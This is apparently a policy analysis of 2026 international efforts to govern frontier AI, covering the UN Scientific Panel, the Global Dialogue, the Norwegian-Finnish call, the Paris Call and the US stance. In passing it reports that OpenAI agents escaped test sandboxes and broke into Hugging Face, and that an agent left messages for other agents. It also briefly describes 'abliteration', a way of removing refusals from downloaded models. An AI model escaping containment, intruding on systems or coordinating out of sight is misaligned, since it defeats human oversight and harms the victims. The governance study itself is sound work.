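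The objection to the present arrangement is that the Panel sees mostly what companies choose to publish. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel criticised developers for testing their own systems, then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. For instance, its account of the latest hacking abilities cites Anthropic's announcement about its Mythos model, although the Firefox figures come from Mozilla, which makes the browser.

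Published evidence can be misleading even when it is all true. By California's count, a panel relying on OpenAI's public reports would have found at most a third of the cases in which the company lost control of agents. Such a panel would also have made the companies that disclosed the most look the most dangerous. The UN calls the Panel an "early-warning system", but the earliest warnings of the July break-in were in OpenAI's internal records.

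The Panel could get better evidence without inspection powers. National regulators and any future overseer could collect confidential incident reports and test results, remove the names and trade secrets, and pass the rest to the Panel. Under its existing mandate, the Panel could use California's planned incident summaries. The framework could ask every participating country to publish such summaries in a common format, so that the Panel could count near misses across countries.

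## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance: where the framework could be discussed

States could begin discussing the framework at the Global Dialogue, the annual meeting where the Scientific Panel presents its findings. Every government can attend, which suits Guterres's wish for inclusion. But the General Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion, and delegations dropped a plan for a negotiated declaration while writing its mandate.

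### Mandate, chairs and outcomes

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel, also sets the Dialogue's mandate. It describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. It lists seven subjects, ranging from safe and trustworthy AI to open-source software, and excludes military AI. Governments meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can also take part if they register.

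The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. States do not have to adopt this summary or act on it.

The co-chairs of the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. A draft from July 2025, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), called for something firmer, "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and other groups could also have endorsed. The version that states adopted in August replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration.

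The co-chairs for 2027 are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both are their countries' ambassadors to the UN.

### The first session in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, by the United Nations' current count, though many accounts say about 170. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

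Guterres said that 111 of the countries were new to discussions on AI. He probably did not mean this literally, because every UN member could join the Assembly's negotiations on AI in 2024 and 2025. He may have been referring to the major AI initiatives, because a similar number of countries, 118, were outside all of them.

Guterres's opening speech in July, in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, already contained much of the Bridgetown proposal. Under safety, the first of his four priorities, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He repeated this request almost word for word in the Security Council in November. But in July he set no deadline, and he asked for independent oversight only in a proposed pledge for companies whose AI systems children can access.

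His second priority was human rights. He said machines can inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but humans must make those decisions. His third priority was capacity. Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

In July, Guterres used transparency, the fourth priority, to mean that AI companies should disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use. A government that supported transparency in Geneva has therefore not necessarily accepted the incident reporting he asked for in Bridgetown.

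Delegates then split their time among four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The format was a reasonable way to collect views from 163 delegations, but it left little room for bargaining, and nobody could settle the definition of a serious incident that way. In the safety session, panellists had three minutes each, and the organisers cut off the microphones of delegates who ran over. At one point everyone had four minutes to find a stranger and agree on a single priority for the co-chairs.

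### Agreement and disagreement on safety

Most speakers in the safety session wanted national rules to be compatible without being identical. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-led the theme, said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. She wanted countries to work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages before the 2027 session. Countries could later start to recognise each other's tests and audits.

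Several participants supported incident reporting. Latvia wanted minimum compatibility between countries' reports. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that when an AI system fails in one country, there is no guarantee that regulators elsewhere will hear about it before the same failure happens there. She spoke on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. OpenAI's agents escaped from those tests the next day.

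Speakers disagreed more about how far common rules should go. A senior EU data protection official wanted the same basic safety and ethical rules for AI to apply everywhere, just as, he said, the same aviation safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Brazil insisted that each state keep the right to its own regulations. An academic from Mexico asked for binding minimum rules in every country, whereas Gill said the aim was not to merge national approaches into one model. France wanted states to cooperate on independent evaluation of models before release, which is close to the fifth part of Guterres's framework.

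According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, the American delegate, Katie Strickland, stressed the benefits of widespread and responsible adoption. She said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, and she wanted industry to help shape standards. Her position is compatible with common testing but fits less well with oversight that is independent of the companies.

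*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The states that would negotiate a safety framework are therefore less focused on safety than the companies, academics and campaigners observing the negotiations. Many states may want help building capacity in return for their support.

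The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw views beginning to converge in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
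- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for them to meet.

None of the four areas mentions tests of frontier models, capability thresholds or independent oversight, and none contains a ban. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, including a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

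The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months before Bridgetown, it was therefore still unsettled which systems Guterres's proposed framework would apply to, what it would address first and who would oversee it.

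States are divided even on the third area. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their statements on human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was universal access to AI, which could produce real commitments, according to the analysis.

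### Three recommendations from the leaders of the safety theme

Bogantes Zamora led the theme with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. In September they set out three steps they thought the UN could take immediately with no downside.

First, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel from the Scientific Panel into the Dialogue before May 2027. They write that scientists and diplomats now have no structured way to talk to each other. This is slightly overstated, since the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. But a presentation at the Dialogue comes too late to help diplomats who are already drafting. A more useful channel would let the Dialogue's co-chairs send the Panel questions in the winter, such as how often agents escape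 from test environments, and get a short brief back before the session.

Second, they want a common reference baseline for safety, based on human rights law and assembled from existing texts. They name the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and standards from ISO and NIST. Each country could then see the existing minimum and decide what to build domestically. This resembles Gill's description of the framework as something countries use to develop their own safety systems.

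The baseline would cover some of what Guterres asked for, but much less of the testing and oversight.

| Part of Guterres's proposal | What the existing texts offer | What states would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Company promises to assess and reduce severe risks | A way to stop companies from dropping those promises |
| Common testing | Risk thresholds that each company sets for itself | Comparable tests and shared thresholds |
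| Safeguards and standards | General standards for managing AI risks | Specific standards, for instance for sandboxes |
| Transparency | Published safety policies and voluntary questionnaires | Duties to report incidents and near misses |
| Independent oversight | Encouragement to use outside evaluators | An overseer that the company does not choose |
| Help for poorer countries | General calls for cooperation | Money, trained staff and computing power |

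The baseline is broader than the proposal in one respect, its foundation in human rights law, which could make it harder to agree on.

Beyond the baseline, the two call for independent tests before release, but they call for reports only on incidents that happen after a system is deployed. This would exclude a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

Even a baseline made of existing texts would take some work. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the safety session that the company had tried to match up different rules using AI and failed. He said that transparency in the ISO standards meant a company could explain its model, but under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A Japanese adviser was more optimistic, saying that his government was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia and had found far more in common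 than gaps. The two accounts are compatible, because texts can share a principle but require different documents from companies.

Third, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund, modelled on the one that supports the IPCC, so that poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups can attend. The resolution only encourages donors to pay for travel. They also propose a few cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators from several countries supervise a trial of the same AI product. These differ from the sealed test environments that developers use. A small group of countries would run the trials and share the results with everyone.

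Money would not remove every obstacle to attending. Geetha Raju, an Indian researcher who was due to speak about incident reporting in the safety session, could not get a visa in time, so a colleague spoke for her. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York could cause such problems.

### How the Panel, the Dialogue and the framework could fit together

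Finlay told the safety session that "the panel provides the evidence, the dialogue provides the direction". The framework would add a written record of what states have agreed to do.

The reporting of near misses is one example of how this might work. The Panel has already defined loss of control, and it could report what is known about agents escaping from test environments. At the Dialogue, governments could discuss with companies and researchers whether a developer should have to report an escape that harmed nobody. The framework would then record the answer, with a definition, a deadline and the authority that receives the reports.

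The Dialogue could not receive the incident reports itself, because its delegates meet for only two days a year and a warning about agents escaping from a sandbox has to reach other developers within days. The delegates can still discuss the previous year's failures. UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, published before the Dialogue's launch meeting in September 2025, described sharing significant AI incidents as one of the Dialogue's purposes, although the resolution does not mention incidents.

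Nobody has the job of turning the views from the Dialogue's discussion in New York into a framework text that states can accept or reject. This is the weak point in the division of labour, and states could fix it in at least three ways.

The easiest option is to use the consultations that Williams and Cha already have to hold. Governments could name frontier safety as a priority area and agree on a few definitions without a new mandate. The result would probably still be a list of subjects to work on, with few instructions for developers or regulators.

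The Assembly could instead order negotiations, either through a separate resolution or as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The common understandings are meant to contribute to that review. The Assembly would appoint two ambassadors to write a draft and lead the talks, and the Dialogue could serve as a public hearing on the draft. This option fits Guterres's request best, because every state could take part and someone would be responsible for the text. However, delegations removed the word "negotiations" from the Dialogue's mandate in 2025, even though those negotiations would have produced only a declaration.

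A group of willing states could also write a draft outside the UN and bring it to the Dialogue for comments. That would be faster, but most countries would again be reacting to a text that others had written. The group could reduce this problem by including developing countries from the start and revising the draft in response to the Dialogue's comments.

### Duplication and size

Some critics think the UN should stay out of this work. Before the Dialogue existed, Kerry (2024) argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* that countries were already cooperating on AI through fast-growing networks. He wanted the UN to promote access to AI and build capacity rather than form a "superstructure" over those networks. The OECD and the G7 already have their own AI texts, and governments have held AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India.

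The usual reply is that these groups leave most countries out. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* agrees that the UN should not displace other efforts, but says the UN can bring together more countries than the OECD or the G7. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place to compare approaches and, where appropriate, make them work together. South Africa's delegate took a similar view in Geneva, crediting the OECD, Hiroshima and EU texts with helping establish a shared baseline but complaining that governance was still fragmented.

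This reply is convincing for a meeting where countries compare rules, but it would be less so if the Dialogue began writing its own tests, since the network of AI safety institutes already does that with more expertise. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's baseline avoids this problem by reusing what exists.

The other complaint is that a meeting of 193 states is too large to decide anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) defends the Dialogue but concedes that its inclusiveness, the source of its legitimacy, also makes agreement harder. Tanner and colleagues describe a July meeting of AI policy experts where some found the Geneva discussions abstract. Participants also noted that only one more session of the Dialogue was certain. The resolution calls for annual sessions but lets the Assembly reconsider the whole arrangement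 during the 2027 review.

The same 193 states adopted the Global Digital Compact and the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, so the size of the group alone does not prevent decisions. But a framework with independent oversight would require much more of them than either agreement did.

One expert at the July meeting thought the UN's most plausible role was "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks. The safety institutes would then develop tests, the OECD would collect incident reports, and the Dialogue would give other countries a chance to question both. States could do much of this without a new agreement, but they would still need one to decide who checks the developers.

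## Two government declarations of autumn 2026: the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call

Two groups of governments took up parts of that question in autumn 2026 without waiting for the rest of the UN. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Norwegian-Finnish call) on 21 September, and Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Both are non-binding, which is partly why governments could join them so quickly.

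### Who joined the Norwegian-Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published the one-page call the day before Guterres's last address to the General Assembly. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around "testing safeguards" and entered real-world systems without permission. It doesn't name OpenAI, but the description fits the Hugging Face break-in.

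The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group was broader than the usual set of rich democracies, but it included nobody from Latin America or the Caribbean.

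More countries soon joined, half of them within four days. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries after one day, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 on 25 September. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the total at about 30 on 2 November, and by 20 November it had reached 32 states and the European Commission.

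Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all missing at first. Not all of them opposed the idea. France published its own text seven weeks later, and Britain was already planning to seek a global agreement through the G20.

### The three demands

The leaders' first demand is that developers have transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and that qualified evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because a company can bind only itself, and binding its competitors would take a law. Many of the signatories could propose such a law at home, but they do not promise to. If the requirement exists only in companies' own protocols, they can delete it, as several have done with earlier promises to pause.

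Like Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's proposal, this demand would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The leaders also ask for more testing without asking developers to contain the models better during tests.

The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". This is the most practical of the three demands, since safety institutes and the OECD already do some of the work. However, it covers only "serious" incidents, so the case of an agent that left messages for other agents in May and harmed nobody might not qualify.

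The third demand is the most ambitious. The leaders want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution with three abilities:

- It could set standards, which would overlap with the work of ISO and the safety institutes.
- It could "enable verification". That might mean sending inspectors, but it could also mean approving the laboratories that check developers or supplying them with methods.
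- It could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. No international body does this for AI.

Suppose states have agreed that a model crosses a threshold once it can break into a well-defended company network without help. An evaluator finds that a new model can do this and tells the institution, which calls governments together within days. The governments might ask the developer to delay the release, or to let banks and power companies use the model first to find and fix their own weaknesses. The World Health Organization has a comparable procedure for dangerous outbreaks. Its director-general convenes a committee of experts, and can then declare an international emergency and issue recommendations.

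For that to work, states would have to agree on the thresholds and on a duty to report that a model has crossed one, because the developer will usually know first and has a commercial reason to keep quiet. They would also need some idea of what to do once they meet, or the institution could convene 193 governments without producing any response. Even so, a threshold meeting has one advantage over incident reporting, because governments could act on what a model can do before it has harmed anybody.

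The leaders ask states only to "explore" such an institution. A government could satisfy that with a working group.

### Who signed the Paris Call

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also took part, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

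Counts of the signatories differ because the Call stayed open and governments published their lists at different times.

| Date in November 2026 | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 states | 10 |
| 10 | 9 states | 9 |
| 20 | 17 states | 10 developers |
| 23 | 18 leaders | 11 AI leaders |

The first row comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had been among the first to sign the Norwegian-Finnish call. The second row comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The figures for 20 and 23 November may not measure quite the same thing, because two leaders from one country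 can sign, as Finland's did in September.

Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, and OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, both signed the Paris Call. The Canadian list also includes four research and civil society groups. One is LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel. The Panel must not recommend policies, so governments that dislike the Call may now ask how neutral its co-chair is.

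Small differences in wording suggest that drafting continued until late. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, add "verification".

### What states and companies promised in Paris

The Paris Call is longer than the Norwegian-Finnish call and more specific. Signatories used firm verbs for some promises and soft ones for others.

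| Who | Promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "are committed to" |
| Everyone | Publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository | "agree to" |
| Everyone | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | "commit" |
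| Everyone | Share information on serious incidents and early warning signs | "committed to" sharing in general, but only "recognize the value" of the details |
| States | Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | "recognize the need" |
| States | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | "commit" |
| Companies | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | "commit" |
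| Companies | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "commit", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Companies | Build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | "commit" |
| Companies | Deal with the removal of safeguards from models | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Companies | Monitor new capabilities in real time, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and protect researchers who report problems | "recognize the importance" |
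| Companies | Set up a clear governance structure with independent oversight | "are committed to working on" |

The promise about shutdowns goes further than anything in the Norwegian-Finnish call because it applies to models that the public never sees. It would have covered OpenAI's prototype in July. However, OpenAI could already stop its tests but lacked a rule for when to do so. The signatories promised a way to shut models down without agreeing on when to use it.

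Developers also cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. Users can remove the safeguards from these copies with "abliteration", which alters a model's internal numbers so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In Paris, companies acknowledged this danger and the benefits of downloadable models in the same sentence. Several of the signatories release such models, so a firmer promise would have hurt their business.

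The Call's signatories want to share information about "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. That phrase could have covered the warning signs at OpenAI in May, and a state that wants Guterres's framework to cover near misses could copy it. However, the Call sets no deadline for reports and doesn't specify whom OpenAI should have contacted. The signatories want only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

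The pledge of strict compliance is weaker than it sounds because it depends on standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and some authorities have set very few. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, whose federal government did not sign. In the EU, they already have to follow the AI Act, whether or not they signed the Paris Call.

The company signatures affected the text most clearly on outside evaluation. In September, leaders who did not have to negotiate with developers called for mandatory testing. In November, developers agreed to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which would allow a company to keep choosing its evaluators, as OpenAI did after the break-in. In return, the governments got named companies to sign promises themselves, whereas the leaders in September only told companies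 what to do.

States promised less than the companies did. States alone made two promises, one on whistleblowers and one on liability. The whistleblower promise is firm and quite useful. The liability promise matters more to a foreign bank that an AI agent has attacked, because it would help settle who pays, which none of the six parts of Guterres's framework covers. But states have so far only recognised that their laws need to deal with liability.

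### CeSIA's criticism

The French group CeSIA immediately objected that the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reported. Stanciuc's article says that companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing, but that there are no shared risk limits. CeSIA is a small Paris think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI. Its executive director, Segerie (2026), lists a "Red Lines initiative" for binding international agreements among its main activities, so it was likely to object to a voluntary text. It had made a similar complaint about the AI summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, which drew delegations from more than 80 countries. Its newsletter on that summit was headed *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), after the seven themes of the final declaration.

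The criticism that the Paris Call lacks limits is fair. Under the Call, a developer that finds its new model twice as good at hacking as the last one should disclose this, support an outside evaluation where appropriate and be able to shut the model down. But the Call has no rule on whether the developer may release the model. One company could hold such a model back and another could sell it immediately, and both would have met their commitments. Companies had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to set their own levels of intolerable risk, and the Paris Call brought them no closer to a shared one.

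None of the signatories seems to have answered CeSIA directly. Macron described the result much more positively, writing on the day of the meeting that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and the responsibility of developers. The best defence of the Call is probably that a common limit means little until institutes agree on how to measure, since two institutes can get very different scores from the same model. The Call's first promise is to build common methods. This defence will weaken if the signatories have neither methods nor limits a year from now.

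*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The groups want the EU to enforce its existing rules fully, using fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want it to check what developers report about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

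The name of that board resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, used to chair. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on standards, apply them at home and review one another. If Canada has something similar in mind, it would fit fairly well into a framework that is not a treaty.

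### Macron's condition for market access

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed that companies be given market access in return for accepting the Call's principles. This condition would give the Call some force, and ICAO's standards get much of their force in the same way. It would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Google and Meta would have to accept the same principles as OpenAI and Microsoft or give up their customers in the participating countries.

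However, a company could accept the principles without following them, because signing requires almost nothing of it and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves it plenty of room afterwards. Governments would need to turn the principles into requirements that an authority can check, which would amount to regulation. The EU already has such regulation in the AI Act, which lets the Commission remove a model from the market and applies to companies whether or not they sign the Paris Call. France could not easily impose the condition alone, since the EU makes most of the rules for its single market.

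The condition would add more outside the EU than inside it. Canada, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom had all signed by 10 November, and together with the EU they would be too large a market for any developer to ignore easily, although a ban would also hurt users in those countries. The condition would do little about models that anyone can download, since developers can release them without making a sale or having an office in the country.

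Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that Macron also called for a ban on AI that endangers children. He may find it easier to start with this narrower case, because voters in most countries would support it and regulators have long experience of removing dangerous children's products from sale.

### The two declarations beside Guterres's proposal

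| | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call | Guterres's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Leaders and ministers of willing states, and the European Commission | Willing states, AI developers and some research groups | All UN member states would agree on it; none has yet |
| Models covered | Frontier models | Frontier models, in places including training and internal use | "Advanced AI models", with the limits still open |
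| Testing before release | "Mandatory", with independent evaluation | No fixed requirement; outside evaluation where appropriate | Common testing and independent evaluation, with no timing given |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and warning signs, with rapid alerts | Serious incidents and near misses |
| New institution | States should explore one | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism for incidents | Independent oversight by bodies he did not name |
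| Enforcement | None | National authorities; Macron would add market access | None stated |
| Support for poorer countries | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but no money | Easier access to test methods and results, but no money | Help with the other parts; a separate fund has a target of $3 billion |

Most of Guterres's six parts already appear in one declaration or the other, in language that some governments have accepted. His staff could draft a good part of a framework from the two, but they would find much less to borrow on independent oversight. The September call mentions an institution that states might create, and the November one describes companies as "working on" oversight of themselves. Neither declaration names an overseer or provides one with a budget or the right to enter buildings.

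Both groups also offer little support to poorer countries. They want test results to reach every region, which would help a health ministry that cannot run its own tests. But published results are of limited use to a ministry with nobody who can interpret them, and neither group offered to pay for someone who can.

### Preparing a universal framework or replacing it

The signatories present the declarations as preparation. In September, leaders addressed their most important demand to UN member states, and the Paris signatories cite both that call and a Security Council meeting on AI. New countries can join either text. Small groups are also good places to test wording. If 18 governments and 11 companies cannot agree on what a "precursor signal" is, it is better to find out before 193 delegations negotiate the term.

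The 32 states behind the Norwegian-Finnish call make up about a sixth of the UN's members. If every member voted on a General Assembly resolution, it would need 97 votes to pass, so the 32 would have to win over another 65 states.

Earlier declarations suggest that a coalition can also lose important members as its texts become more demanding. In 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* shows that they included the United States and China. They agreed on little more than an "urgent need to understand and collectively manage potential risks". The next year in Seoul, 27 countries signed a ministerial statement that named specific dangers, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. The United States was among them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen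 work on severe AI risks*, but China was not. Neither country signed the declarations of September and November 2026. Politics in both countries also changed over those three years, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

The coalitions risk replacing the framework. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once. Canada has its proposed board, and Britain has its G20 plans. A large foreign ministry can send people to all of these, but a small one has to choose, and it may reasonably pick the meeting where the big markets are represented. Governments that have already signed two declarations could also feel that they have done their part before the UN has a draft.

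Macron's condition would go furthest in this direction. If the EU, Britain and Japan required developers to meet the Paris principles, those principles would in effect bind any company in the world that wanted to sell to them. FATF's rules spread in much the same way. Countries elsewhere might well benefit, because a developer that builds a shutdown mechanism for its European customers has probably built it for everyone. But they would have had no say in what the rules cover, and the issues that matter most to them, such as testing in their own languages, could remain low priorities.

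The risk is smaller for the Norwegian-Finnish call, which leaves the new institution for UN members to design. Norway also seems keen to keep working on the subject. It will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations, British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways their initiatives could support cooperation across multilateral forums.

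When the signatories bring their work to the UN will affect how much say other countries have in it. Countries that were not in Paris could change the Paris Call's language on warning signs if the signatories took it to the Global Dialogue in May 2027 as a draft, with its definitions still open. If the signatories arrived with a finished text and a market condition attached, those countries could only accept or reject it.

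## The United States and China: the countries where most frontier models are built

AFP's report on the Bridgetown summit called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China are each trying to get ahead in the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to Scientific Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. The two governments respond very differently when others ask them for common rules.

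### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred cooperation between sovereign nations to bureaucratic management. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The United States therefore objected to UN authority over AI, but not to every use of the UN.

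Trump's position had changed little a year later. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On 19 November, four days before the Bridgetown summit, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that he opposed it because it could hamper innovation.

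Bessent, the treasury secretary, added a security argument the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On this view, any rule that slows American labs makes the country less safe unless it verifiably slows Chinese labs equally.

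AFP's report from Bridgetown quotes no American official. Xinhua's account of Guterres's speech to the Security Council the next day mentions no American reply, and neither does the summary of the debate in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). So Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are the best evidence of how his government views the proposal.

The United States does sign international texts on AI when it agrees with them. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

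It also tests models at home. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gives NIST only a consultative role. American experts could contribute a lot to common testing if their government let them, but the security agencies are less likely than NIST to share what they find.

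### The White House accord

Trump and six AI executives signed a voluntary code of conduct, officially named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Google and Meta signed this code but not the Paris Call six weeks later.

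The accord has four voluntary points. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main checks:

- Each company adopts "robust internal controls". These include monitoring what its models can do and stopping them from hacking into other systems.
- It works with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
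- A committee of its board of directors reads the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

These checks would have been useful at OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. An auditor who interviewed those employees could have taken their concerns to the board. But the accord appears to let the company choose its auditor, and the published accounts mention no requirement that the auditor warn the government or a possible victim.

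Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. He thinks outside inspection is impractical because the models are so complex, and he expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the enterprise.

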